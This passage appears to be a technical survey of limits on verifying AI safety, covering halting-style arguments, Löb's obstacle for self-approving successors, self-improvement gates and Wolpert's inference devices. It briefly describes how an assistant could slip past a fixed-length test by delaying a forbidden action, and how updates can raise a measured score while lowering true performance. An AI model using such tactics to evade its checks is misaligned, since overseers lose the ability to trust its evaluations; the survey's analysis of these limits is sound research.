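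Some results about neural networks also suggest limits on checking, but they are weaker than the argument from `defy`. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a proof that checking an alignment property over all inputs is NP-hard for feed-forward networks, which pass each input through a fixed series of layers. NP-hard means that a fast method for every network would also give fast methods for thousands of search problems that have none so far. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* gives a similar result for fixed finite systems, where safety is decidable but PSPACE-hard, which is at least as difficult. It calls this intractability insurmountable, but both results rule out fast checking only if certain conjectures, such as P ≠ NP, are true. The argument from `defy` needs no conjecture. Both results also concern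 the hardest cases in a large class, and a developer can choose a network that is easier to check.

### How often short tests fail

To see how often the difficulty arises without an adversary, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. Only 1.6% were unsafe, and most of those opened the safe almost at once. An 8-step test missed 30.2% of the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, a 16-step test missed 2.9% and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. Tests of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe programs of any length.

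For confidentiality, by contrast, lengthening the test beyond 64 steps did not reduce the rate of wrong rejections, which stayed between 0.03% and 0.37% of compliant programs, depending on program length. The 1,024-step test wrongly rejected 5,433 programs. Each of them published the same endless sequence in both runs but at different speeds, so one run was ahead of the other wherever the test stopped.

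The safety figures are encouraging for a gatekeeper that checks random code, but an assistant's code isn't random. An assistant that wanted to get past a 128-step test could write a program that counts down from 1,000 and then opens the safe. It would need only some idea of how long the test runs, not self-reference or an unsolved problem in mathematics. The experiment also leaves out programs whose status the software could not determine, and these may be the hard ones.

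### A question that a trusted system cannot answer

For any sound rulebook, there is also a safe program that it doesn't cover. The program searches through all possible certificates for one showing that the program itself is safe, and opens the safe if it finds one. (A standard theorem by Kleene lets a program use its own text this way.) If the rulebook covered the program, the search would succeed and the safe would open, so the rulebook would be unsound. A sound rulebook therefore doesn't cover the program, so the search never ends and the safe stays shut. The program is only slightly longer than the rulebook's own test.

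Anyone who knows that the rulebook is sound can see that this program is safe. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) use the same observation in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* to prove a theorem about AI systems that either answer a question or reply "don't know". A system is accurate if every answer it gives is correct, and trusted if people assume that it is accurate. It has human-level reasoning if it has at least some chance of solving any problem for which a person has a provably correct solution. The theorem states that no system that is accurate and trusted has human-level reasoning.

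Panigrahy and Sharan's *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* appeared at FORC 2026, a conference on responsible computing. The first version of the paper used "safety" for what the published version calls accuracy, and "AGI" for what it calls human-level reasoning. "Accuracy" is the better term because a system that never says anything false can still do harm.

In the simplest form of the proof, the system, A, is asked whether a program stops on every input. The proof assumes that A always finishes and always gives the same answer to the same question.

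```
define ask_A():
    if A(ask_A) == "always stops":
        loop forever
    else:
        stop
```

1. If A answered "always stops", the program would loop forever and the answer would be false. An accurate A therefore never gives this answer.
2. Since A replies with something else, the program stops.
3. The answer "does not always stop" would also be false, so A can only reply "don't know".
4. A person who assumes that A is accurate can follow these steps and conclude that the program always stops.

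An actual AI system might run forever, or answer differently each time. To cover these cases, Panigrahy and Sharan use a program that never runs A. It takes as input another program P and a record, which should be a complete log of A's run on P:

```
define check_log(P, record):
    if record is not a valid run of A on P:
        return 0
    if record ends with "always stops":
        return "Not" + P(P, record)
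    return 0
```

If A is accurate, `check_log` always stops, because checking a finite log always finishes and `check_log` runs P only when A has concluded that P always stops. Suppose some run of A concludes that `check_log` always stops. Given its own text and the log of that run, `check_log` would have to return "Not" followed by its own result on the same input, which is impossible. So no run of A can correctly conclude that `check_log` always stops.

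Panigrahy and Sharan extend the theorem to other properties, including whether a program ever enters a harmful state, provided that A always halts and never enters such a state itself. They also prove a time-limited version, in which for any T there is a program that A cannot settle in slightly less than T steps, even though a short proof shows that the program doesn't halt within T steps. Another version allows A to be uncertain. If the probability that A answers "halts" is always within 0.25 of the true probability of halting, then A abstains on some program that halts with a probability of at least 0.99. Requiring A to be within 0.25 every time is much stricter than ordinary calibration, which requires only that forecasts of 70%, for example, come true about 70% of the time.

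### Where the human advantage comes from

The person in step 4 succeeds where A fails because they make an extra assumption, that A is accurate, and not because they reason better than A. A second machine, B, can be built on the same assumption. B answers "always stops" for `ask_A` and copies A on everything else. If A is accurate, then so is B, and B answers the question that A cannot.

Panigrahy and Sharan anticipate this and reply that the construction can be repeated for B. They are right, but a third machine can then answer the new question, just as a person who trusts B can. The theorem shows that every accurate system has a question about itself that it cannot answer, but it does not show that people can answer a question that no machine can.

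People have similar blind spots. The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem shows that minds are not machines, and the physicist Roger Penrose later defended a related view. One old reply to Lucas uses the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone else can assert it without contradiction, but that doesn't make them more intelligent than Lucas. Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not trying to separate human reasoning from all AI, and they mention the objection that people cannot be certain their own reasoning is sound.

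The extra assumption that A is accurate may also be false, since the paper's definition allows people to trust a system on incomplete evidence. If A is inaccurate, it may answer "always stops", and `ask_A` will then loop forever while the people who trusted A believe they have proved that it stops. They have proved only that the program stops if A is accurate. A can state this conditional too, but it must not assert that the program stops without the condition. That restriction becomes a real handicap when a system must vouch for a successor that reasons as it does.

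The practical loss for an overseer seems small. A checker that outputs "don't know" for programs built around a copy of itself can still be useful for all other programs. Panigrahy and Sharan speculate that self-referential calls to an AI system "may not be implausible" once systems have general-purpose capabilities. But developers will usually have no reason to write a program that calls an AI and then does the opposite of what it predicts.

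### Whether complexity puts a case out of reach

In 1974 the mathematician Gregory Chaitin proved a version of Gödel's theorem that uses Kolmogorov complexity. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) illustrates it with the standard axioms of set theory. Suppose the axioms have a complexity of 5,000 bits, meaning that the shortest program that lists all their theorems is 5,000 bits long. Most 6,000-bit strings have a complexity above 5,000 bits, but the axioms cannot prove this about any of them.

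Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, applies the idea to AI. Let x be a record of a situation, an AI system's output and a policy, let P(x) mean that the output complies with the policy, and let K(x) be the complexity of the record. The theorem states that for any fixed, sound system of proof and any large enough n, there is no x for which the system proves

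P(x) and K(x) > n.

The proof resembles the one that no program computes Kolmogorov complexity. If some string x could be proved to have complexity greater than n bits, a short program could search through all proofs until it found such a proof, then print x. That program would be a description of x far shorter than n bits, contradicting what was proved. Hasan concludes from this that a fixed sound verifier cannot certify compliant cases above some level of complexity.

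The theorem is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. The theorem rules out proving both halves of the statement together, but by Chaitin's result the second half is already unprovable alone, and a verifier needs to prove only P(x). Calude and Jürgensen's *Is Complexity a Source of Incompleteness?* points out that ordinary arithmetic proves n + 1 = 1 + n for every number n, however complex n is. Similarly, a verifier checking that a vehicle kept to a 30 km/h limit only has to read the speed in the record, even if millions of pixels of camera noise make the record enormously complex.

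The conclusion is true for some policies. If a policy covers everything an arbitrary program will ever do, such as never opening a safe, any sound verifier fails to certify infinitely many compliant cases. Only finitely many cases have a complexity below any given bound, so some of the uncertified cases must exceed it. But the verifier misses them because of the halting problem, not because of their complexity.

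Hasan recommends that each output come with a proof of its compliance, so that the verifier only has to check the proof. This can save the verifier a great deal of work, because finding a proof is often much harder than checking it. But it doesn't enlarge the set of outputs the verifier can certify, because nobody can attach a proof of compliance if the proof system contains none.

### Refusing whatever lacks a certificate

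Pérez-Acle distinguishes the programs a gatekeeper must admit from the larger set it may admit, so the gatekeeper doesn't have to identify every program it may admit. A gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict can meet its obligations exactly when some decidable set contains every program it must admit and no forbidden one. For example, if the only programs it must admit are those that load a number and return it, it can recognise them by their text and refuse everything else.

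If the certificates are sound, this policy can err only by refusing safe programs. The risk of disaster therefore doesn't grow with the number of programs the assistant submits or how cleverly it writes them.

Engineers already use this approach. Linux has a verifier for small programs that extend its core, and it admits only those it can prove safe. In proof-carrying code, each program comes with a proof for the recipient to check. Other systems restrict the program while it runs. The Ethereum network limits how much computation each transaction can use, and a runtime monitor blocks a forbidden operation when a program attempts it.

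The number of safe programs a checker rejects depends on its method. In an exhaustive test of small finite models, Pérez-Acle found that the crudest rule, which admits a model only if the forbidden operation appears nowhere in it, accepted 71.9% of the safe models with three states but only 47.3% of those with five. The acceptance rate of the equivalent rule for confidentiality fell from 35.3% to 10.9%. Better methods reject far fewer safe programs. In a test of all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a simple language, sound methods determined whether the program was safe in 98.2% of cases and were never wrong.

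An assistant can often rewrite a program that the gatekeeper has refused so that it can be certified. For example, if the Goldbach program is changed to stop after a million even numbers, running it once is enough to certify it. The new version does less than the original, but for most purposes a program with a generous time limit is just as useful.

Refusing to run an uncertified program is a safe default only when doing nothing is safe. If the program controls a ventilator, a gatekeeper that blocks it may harm the patient. Blocking it also breaks the responsiveness rule, because a program that isn't allowed to run can't respond to anyone.

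A certificate also covers only the exact statement it proves. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) wrote a deliberately misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. This version replaced an exact equation with a subtraction that gives 0 whenever the true result would be negative, so the primes 3 and 3 counted as a solution for every even number from 6 upwards, including 20. The proof is valid and passed all six checks that Karazoupis ran. But a gatekeeper that accepted it as a certificate for the Goldbach program would be running a program that nobody has shown to be safe.

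## A system proving that its successor is safe

A gatekeeper that demands certificates can check programs one at a time. Approving an AI that will find its own certificates and act on them is harder, because it also means approving decisions the AI has not yet made. An AI faces this problem when it builds a successor or rewrites part of itself. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) looked for agents that "tile", meaning that each one approves successors built like itself. They showed that a theorem published by the logician Martin Löb in 1955 is an obstacle for agents that rely only on formal proof.

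### Löb's theorem

Let T be a consistent formal theory that includes basic arithmetic, and let □φ stand for the statement "T proves φ", which arithmetic can express by encoding proofs as numbers. The formula □φ → φ means only that φ is true if T proves it, but Löb's theorem states that T proves this formula only if T already proves φ. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains that a proof system can prove its own proofs reliable only for statements it can already prove.

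The proof of the theorem needs three rules, which *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) calls the Löb conditions:

- Necessitation: if T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
- Axiom K: T proves □(φ → χ) → (□φ → □χ).
- Axiom 4: T proves □φ → □□φ.

Suppose T proves □φ → φ. A diagonal construction gives a sentence ψ that T proves equivalent to □ψ → φ. Roughly, ψ means "if T proves this sentence, then φ".

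1. By necessitation and Axiom K, T proves □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ).
2. By Axiom 4, T proves □ψ → □□ψ, so it also proves □ψ → □φ.
3. With the assumption □φ → φ, T proves □ψ → φ.
4. This is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ, and by necessitation it proves □ψ.
5. From □ψ and □ψ → φ, T proves φ.

If φ is a falsehood such as 0 = 1, then □φ → φ means that T is consistent. Löb's theorem therefore implies Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency.

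The difficulty also arises outside AI, in the standard logics of knowledge and belief. These logics include the Löb conditions and also assume that knowledge is true or that beliefs are consistent. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* points out that these logics become inconsistent once agents can form self-referential sentences, and proposes two weaker logics that avoid this.

### Why an agent rejects its own copy

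Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove in T that the action is safe. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule but has more computing power. The agent cannot work out everything the successor will do, or it would not need the successor. It knows only that the successor will take an action b if it finds a proof in T that b is safe. To approve the successor on that basis, the agent must prove

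□Safe(b) → Safe(b), for every action b.

Suppose an agent reasons in a theory T, and its successor takes an action only if T proves the action safe. To approve the successor, the agent must prove in T that, for every action b, if T proves b is safe, then b is safe. By Löb's theorem, T proves this for a particular b only if it already proves that b is safe. If T can prove that b is unsafe, the agent would have to prove that T never proves b safe. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so this would prove that T is consistent, which T cannot do if it is consistent. The agent therefore rejects a successor that reasons exactly as it does, even if both are safe.

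Approving a single action is easier than approving a successor. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) observes that an agent delegating to a successor must affirm every judgment the successor might ever make. One remedy it mentions is to forbid the successor to act and use it only to prove theorems. The original agent can then check each proof before acting on it, but it can act no faster than it can check the proofs.

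Another remedy is to give the original agent a stronger theory than its successor. Let T₀ be the base theory, let T₁ add the principle that everything T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same principle about T₁, and so on. An agent using T₅ can approve a successor that uses T₄, which can approve one that uses T₃. The fifth successor uses T₀ and cannot approve any successor that acts on proofs in T₀.

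Starting from T₁₀₀₀₀₀₀ would allow a million generations, and the lost principles might make little difference to everyday work. But each successor would have to use a weaker theory than its predecessor, even though it should be more capable. The designers would also have to choose the number of generations in advance.

### Constructions that avoid the obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also described ways to avoid running out of levels. One replaces the number of remaining levels with a symbol κ, whose value the theory leaves open. An agent and its successor can then use the same theory, because the agent only has to trust the successor's conclusions with κ − 1 in place of κ. The resulting guarantee is weaker and depends on κ. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* calls such constructions clever but nonstandard. It offers an alternative based on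 whether an agent may assert a statement rather than whether the statement is true.

An agent that trusts its future selves too easily can fail to act. Suppose an agent must eventually press a button but can choose the day. Each morning it reasons that its later self will make sure the button gets pressed, so it can safely wait. If every later self reasons the same way, the agent never presses the button. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the procrastination paradox. Agents that trust their future selves without reason tend to be consistent, but some of their beliefs are false.

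In 2014, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares showed that certain proof-based agents can approve similar successors if they can prove some basic facts about their environment. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) showed that one such environment is a causal graph (a diagram of which events influence which) with a particular structure. The broader aim is for an agent to be able to trust a smarter successor by reasoning about how it makes decisions, without knowing what those decisions will be. Fallenstein and Soares named this "Vingean reflection" in 2015, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. As *Embedded Agency* explains, standard decision theory is of little help because it assumes that an agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Such an agent could only know that its successor is rational by already knowing what the successor will do. The results available by 2019 covered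 only limited kinds of agent, such as those that accept any outcome above a threshold.

A 2025 post, *Working through a small tiling result*, gives a simpler construction, which it credits to a proposal made 13 years earlier. A program is asked either whether it wants chocolate or whether it accepts some program Y as its successor. It should take the chocolate, and so should every program in any chain of successors. The natural definition is that a program is good if it takes the chocolate and accepts only good successors. Under this definition, a program that accepts Y when it can prove Y is good cannot prove itself good, because of Löb's obstacle.

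The post changes the definition so that a program is good if it takes the chocolate and, for every successor it accepts, a proof exists that the successor is good:

good(X) ↔ X takes the chocolate, and for every Y: X accepts Y → □good(Y)

A program that takes the chocolate and accepts Y exactly when □good(Y) holds can accept its own copy. Proving that the program is good requires only □good(Y) → □good(Y), which is trivially true.

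This works because the program no longer has to prove that its proofs are true. An outsider must still assume that they are true to conclude that the whole chain takes the chocolate. The construction is also fragile, because the program would reject a successor that requires only a proof that a proof of goodness exists, even though anyone who trusts T would accept that.

### Agents that settle for probabilities

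Löb's theorem applies to proof, but an agent could trust its successor on weaker grounds. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers a "heuristic estimator", which would weigh arguments that fall short of proof. If the estimator learned that a good argument for a conclusion existed, it might raise its estimate without seeing the argument. Löb's theorem does not seem to prevent this, but the proposal depends on an estimator that nobody had yet designed in enough detail to test.

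Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced logical induction in 2016, along with an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes. The defining requirement is that, if the probabilities are treated as prices in a betting market, no trader using an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

One consequence is a form of self-trust. Let Pₙ(φ) be the probability the algorithm assigns to φ on day n, and let m be a later day. In simplified form,

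Pₙ(φ | Pₘ(φ) > p) ≳ p,

where ≳ allows for an error that shrinks to zero as n grows. On learning that it will later consider φ at least 90% likely, the algorithm already considers φ about 90% likely or more. It can therefore defer to a later self that has thought for longer, without knowing what that self will conclude.

The guarantee holds only in the limit, and the algorithm is far too slow to use. A commenter on *Working through a small tiling result* notes that the probabilities can be wrong in finitely many cases. This is a serious weakness for safety, because a single bad successor could be one of those cases.

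Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, apply probabilities to tiling itself. In their definition, an agent trusts a later version of itself if it would not prefer to modify that version when it has the chance. Their agents follow a form of updateless decision theory, which chooses the action the agent would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation it was in. The main theorem states that, under five assumptions, such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. In outline, the proof runs as follows:

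1. A modification forces some later choice. By assumption, it is worth exactly as much as behaving the same way now and making that choice later without being forced.
2. This is worth no more than the best available combination of an action now and a choice later.
3. The agent expects its own decision procedure to do at least as well later as that best combination.
4. Modifying itself therefore gains it nothing.

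Each modification can change the response to only one observation and cannot trigger further modifications. Demski and colleagues acknowledge that step 3 is weak, comparing it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before knowing which move it is. They describe their results as mathematical sketches.

The theorem also concerns stability, and an agent with harmful goals could satisfy its assumptions just as well. Such an agent would see no reason to change its goals. Tiling preserves whatever the designers built into the original agent, so it helps only if they designed that agent correctly.

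Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. *Tiling Without Omniscience* replaces the assumption behind step 3 with a weaker one, that the error averages out to zero as the agent learns. The agent must then either satisfy conditions on how its choices in different situations relate to each other or keep exploring its environment. Demski and colleagues note that exploration is awkward here because an agent can't observe all the consequences of a permanent change to itself in finite time. According to *Understanding Trust Project Update*, a follow-up paper by Demski drops the assumption that self-modifications form a separate class and always work, and instead gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's reasoning. Demski's profile at the training programme MATS describes a more recent question that is closer to what AI companies do, which is when one logical inductor should trust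 another if one stands for human scientific progress and the other for AI progress.

### Gates that accept only improvements

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) study the more common arrangement, which does not require a successor to come with a proof. An AI agent proposes a change to its own code or instructions, and an automated gate, such as a set of tests or another model, accepts or rejects it. The paper proves that no gate that always reaches a verdict can accept all improvements and reject all other changes. The proof builds a candidate that checks the gate's verdict on itself, then fails at its task if accepted and succeeds if rejected.

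Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this result is close to Rice's theorem, but they extend it in two directions. First, they consider a gate that doesn't judge every candidate and only has to pick one improvement from a list whenever the list contains one. This is also impossible in general, even if the gate can read the code that generates the list, because the generator can include a single interesting candidate that fails if the gate picks it and succeeds otherwise. Second, they show that the gate remains impossible even if it can use random coin tosses and err up to a third of the time. Because such a gate always stops, an ordinary program could run it on every possible sequence of tosses, compute the probability that it accepts, and accept whenever that probability is above one half. That program would be a gate that never errs, which the original result rules out.

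The guarantees hold again if the gate has a finite list of candidates and judges each by a score it can compute in a fixed time. It can then run them all and pick one that scores higher than the current agent. But the guarantees cover only the score. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which each update raises the measured score but lowers true performance. This could happen if the test covered only an assistant's first hour of work. Each version could do slightly better in that hour and much worse afterwards, and the gate would accept them all.

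The impossibility results rely on a candidate built around the gate's own decision, and an agent that can't see the gate might be unable to write one. The problem with the measured score doesn't depend on self-reference, so it seems more likely to occur in practice.

### Whether safety survives the next modification

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, by Jose Pascual Gumbau Mezquita, examines whether a system known to be safe stays safe after it modifies itself. It represents self-modification as a rule Φ that turns any program into its next version. If Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one and meets two technical conditions, no method can determine for every program whether Φ preserves its safety status. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property "has the same safety status after modification as before".

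This result is correct, but it doesn't imply Gumbau Mezquita's further claim that certified safety can last only if the system eventually stops changing its behaviour. Suppose programs answer every input with an integer, −1 is the only forbidden answer, and Φ adds 1 to every answer. A program that always answers −2 is safe, but its next version is not, so the theorem applies to Φ. If we start instead with a program that always answers 0, its later versions always answer 1, then 2, then 3, and so on. The behaviour never stops changing, yet we can prove in one line that no version ever answers −1.

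A developer needs assurance about only one such series of versions, and can also choose Φ. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that the theorem may not apply if a system can make only a small, fixed set of changes, though this would limit how much it could improve. Under the paper's definition, any system that has stopped changing is "narrow", including a finished AI that could do every job a person can do.

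According to the paper, a new version that starts work before its checks are complete acts for a while without approval. A developer can avoid this by keeping the old version in service until the checks finish, but this delays the switch.

### Whether a supervisor must be as general as what it supervises

If a simple checker cannot certify an AI, a second AI could supervise it, and a third could supervise the second. Gumbau Mezquita argues that this chain of supervisors never ends, because a supervisor weaker than the AI will miss some violations, and one strong enough to see them all must be a general, self-modifying AI that also needs supervision.

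Both halves of this argument assume too much. A supervisor needs a Turing-complete language to represent everything a program might compute, but even a Python interpreter, which has no intelligence, is Turing-complete. A supervisor also doesn't need to modify itself. If its developers freeze it, the theorem about self-modification no longer applies, and they can spend years examining one fixed program.

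The claim about weak supervisors relies on a result about finite tests. Suppose a scheme looks only at a system's behaviour on a finite set of inputs, and passes every system that behaves well on them. Then there is a series of systems that pass every time and misbehave on other inputs. This result is a good reason not to rely on a predictable test, but it doesn't apply to a supervisor that reads the program, checks a proof, or examines each action before allowing it. For example, a guard that blocks all network access doesn't need to understand what the AI tried to send.

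A simple supervisor is enough to check a simple rule, but judging whether a long research plan serves its stated purpose may require abilities close to the planner's. In that case, the supervisor must be more general because of the task, and the theorems don't establish how general it must be.

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) defines general intelligence relative to a set of tasks, how often each occurs, a measure of performance and a budget of resources. The paper uses an argument like Rice's to show that no procedure, including one the agent runs on itself, can certify this property without errors or omissions. It concludes that self-improvement relying on such self-certification is ill-posed.

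But an AI can improve without certifying that it is general. It can compare two versions on a fixed mix of tasks by sampling some and counting the successes. With 1,000 independent tasks, the measured success rate will usually be within about three percentage points of the true rate. Majumdar's warning about changing tasks matters more than this sampling error, because a small shift in the mix can expose a group of tasks on which the system fails badly, and a sample from the old mix would not reveal those failures.

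### The claim that a program cannot outgrow itself

Yampolskiy (2015) surveyed self-improving software and the limits that computation places on it. According to one argument in this debate, an AI can never produce a better AI because a program cannot produce anything more complex than itself.

The premise is nearly true for a program that receives no input. If program p prints program q, then p is already a description of q, so the Kolmogorov complexity of q is at most the length of p plus a constant:

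C(q) ≤ |p| + c

Running the process for many generations adds little to the length of the program's description. The original program and the number n are enough to describe the nth generation, and specifying n takes about log₂ n more bits. For a million generations, that is about 20 bits.

The conclusion fails because the length of a program's shortest description does not measure its skill. A very short program could play perfect chess by searching every possible continuation to the end of the game, but it would take far too long to choose a move to be useful. Another short program could learn from millions of games against itself and then output a program that chooses good moves in a second. The new program's Kolmogorov complexity is hardly greater than that of the program that produced it, but it plays far better in the time available. The improvement comes from the computing time used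 for learning, which Kolmogorov complexity ignores.

AI systems also take input. A program p that reads data x can print objects of complexity up to roughly |p| + |x|, so the bound rises with every book, experiment or measurement the program takes in, and even with random coin tosses. The argument therefore sets no useful limit on how capable an AI's successors could become.

### Approval by testing

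In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "Gödel machine" that would rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite was worthwhile. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos and colleagues, describes a recent attempt to approximate this design without the proof. It uses coding agents that edit their own code, producing a family tree of versions. Earlier systems of this kind favoured versions with high scores on programming benchmarks. Wang and colleagues found that an agent's score is a poor predictor of how much its descendants will improve, and proposed judging it by its descendants' results instead. This may find agents that are better at programming, but they will not necessarily be safer.

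AI companies also approve new models by testing them, and AI now does part of the work of building them. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the evaluation group METR (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research. It had access to internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate. The estimate also does not cover work that is hard to specify.

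Google DeepMind has given differing accounts of whether AI is accelerating its progress. In October, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company saw no significant acceleration, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. But in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements could be true, because AI assistance might be keeping progress steady as further gains become harder. The interview remark is much less specific than the October figures.

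Löb's theorem limits what a system can prove about its successor's safety, but not how capable that successor can be. It would constrain a developer who refused to deploy any successor without a safety proof from its predecessor, but companies do not require such proofs. Capabilities can therefore grow through generations of models whose safety nobody has proved.

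## Wolpert's limits on devices that predict the world they are in

The halting theorem concerns programs and Löb's theorem concerns formal proofs, so neither applies directly to a weather forecaster, a telescope or a machine that can do things no Turing machine can. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) gives a version of the diagonal argument that covers all of them. It assumes little more than that the predictor is part of the same world as the event it predicts. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) restates the theory with simpler proofs and extends it.

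### Inference devices

Take a forecaster who claims to know in advance whether the sky over Greenwich will be cloudy at noon. At ten o'clock a client asks either "Will it be cloudy?" or "Will it be clear?", and at eleven the forecaster answers yes or no. Wolpert describes such situations with a set U of possible histories of the universe, each covering all of time. The laws of physics matter only because they determine which histories belong to U. Three functions pick out the relevant facts in each history u:

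- X(u), the setup, is everything that goes into the forecast, including the client's question, the weather data and any computer program.
- Y(u), the conclusion, is the forecaster's answer, yes or no.
- Γ(u) is the fact in question, here whether the sky is cloudy or clear at noon.

An inference device is the pair (X, Y). The only requirement is that each of the two answers occurs in at least one history. The device "weakly infers" Γ if, for every value γ that Γ can take, some setup guarantees a correct answer to the question "Is it γ?":

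for every γ there is an x such that, whenever X(u) = x, Y(u) = yes if and only if Γ(u) = γ.

The forecaster therefore needs one setup that always gives the right answer about clouds and one that always gives the right answer about clear sky, so a setup that is right 99% of the time is not enough.

The definition does not refer to time, so Wolpert's theorems apply to observation and memory as well as prediction. If the forecaster answers at one o'clock, after looking out of the window, the same functions describe an observation. If the forecaster answers a day later, they describe a memory.

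### "Will you answer no?"

For every device, there is at least one yes-or-no fact about its world that it cannot infer. One such fact is the device's own conclusion. To infer it, the device would need a setup that always gives the right answer to "Will you answer no?" If the device answers yes, it is wrong because it has not answered no, and if it answers no, it is wrong because it has. With the device's conclusion Y(u) written as 1 for yes and −1 for no, the setup would have to guarantee that Y(u) = −Y(u), which is impossible.

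The same question can look like an ordinary question about physics. In a deterministic universe, let V be the set of all states at noon that follow from states at eleven o'clock in which the forecaster is answering yes. At ten, the client asks, "Will the universe be outside V at noon?" The universe will be outside V exactly if the forecaster answers no, so either answer is wrong.

Wolpert uses this argument against Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in the early 1800s imagined an intellect that knew every force and position in nature and could therefore foresee everything. Such an intellect could not answer every question correctly if it were inside the universe it predicts. The proof does not apply to an intellect outside the universe.

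Neither unlimited computing power nor having the correct answer in memory would help. When the forecaster says yes, the correct answer may be no, and may even be written on a note in the desk drawer, but the forecaster still cannot give it as the answer. Combining many devices under a supervisor that picks the best one for each question would not help either, because the devices and supervisor together form a single device with its own unanswerable question.

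A separate device may still be able to answer the question that the first cannot. Every device fails on some fact, but Wolpert also proves that for any fact that varies between histories, some device infers it. The halting theorem has the same structure.

In Scientific American's *Within Any Possible Universe, No Intellect Can Ever Know It All*, Scott Aaronson says this limit "always seemed pretty obvious to me" and doubts that Laplace would have disagreed, but he thinks it is useful to spell out the assumptions. His remark seems fair for a device answering questions about itself, but Wolpert's results about pairs of devices are less obvious.

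### Alice and Bob

One device infers another if it infers the other's conclusion. Wolpert calls two devices "distinguishable" if every setup of one can occur with every setup of the other. He proves that at most one of two distinguishable devices can infer the other.

Suppose that Alice and Bob could. Alice would have a setup that always gives the right answer to "Will Bob answer yes?", and Bob would have one that always gives the right answer to "Will Alice answer no?" Because the setups are independent, both occur together in some history. There are four possible outcomes:

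| Alice: "Will Bob answer yes?" | Bob: "Will Alice answer no?" | Who is right |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | Alice only |
| yes | no | Bob only |
| no | yes | Bob only |
| no | no | Alice only |

Alice is right only if the two answers match, and Bob is right only if they differ. One of them is therefore wrong whatever they say, so at most one can have the guarantee.

The proof requires that the two devices can be set up independently. Suppose instead that a single switch sets up both devices, and that their answers always match when it is up and always differ when it is down. Then each device infers the other, because the conflicting pair of questions never occurs.

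With three devices, Alice can infer Bob while Bob infers Carol and Carol infers Alice, even if any two of them can be set up independently. This works only if the setups of two devices restrict the setup of the third. If all three setups are free, someone can ask Alice whether Bob will answer yes, Bob whether Carol will answer yes, and Carol whether Alice will answer no. If Alice and Bob are right, all three answers are the same, so Carol is wrong. The same argument applies to a ring of any length, so adding more AIs to a ring in which each predicts the next would not guarantee that all of them are right.

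### Strong inference runs one way

Weak inference concerns the answer that a target actually gives. A more powerful predictor could work out what the target would answer to any input, much as a universal Turing machine can run any program. Wolpert calls this strong inference. Alice strongly infers Bob if, for every setup b of Bob's, she has one setup that guarantees a right answer to "Will Bob answer yes?" and another that does so for "Will Bob answer no?", and each of them also ensures that Bob is in setup b. (Alice does not have to interfere with Bob for this. If she merely learns his setup, we can count it as part of hers.)

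No two devices can strongly infer each other, even if their setups are not independent. Suppose that Alice and Bob could:

1. Pick any setup a of Alice's.
2. Bob then has a setup b that ensures Alice is in a and makes his answer the opposite of hers.
3. Alice in turn has a setup a′ that ensures Bob is in b and makes her answer the same as his.
4. In any history where Alice is in a′, Bob is in b. Their answers must then both match and differ, which is impossible.

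Strong inference is also transitive. If Alice strongly infers Bob and Bob strongly infers Carol, then Alice strongly infers Carol. So devices cannot strongly infer one another in a circle of any length, and at most one device in a universe can strongly infer all the others. Wolpert jokingly calls this a "monotheism theorem".

Inference in one direction is still possible. Wolpert proves that if each setup of a device is compatible with at least three histories, some other device strongly infers the first. This condition is easily met, because the forecaster's setup leaves open countless details elsewhere in the universe. However, the proof uses a device whose setups are so detailed that each one fixes the entire history, so it shows that such a predictor is logically possible but not how to build one.

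To strongly infer Bob, Alice needs two setups for each of his, one that makes her answer match his and another that makes it differ. If Bob has n possible setups, Alice needs at least 2n, which is one more bit of input. Wolpert shows that a device can therefore strongly infer an exact copy of itself only if it has infinitely many setups.

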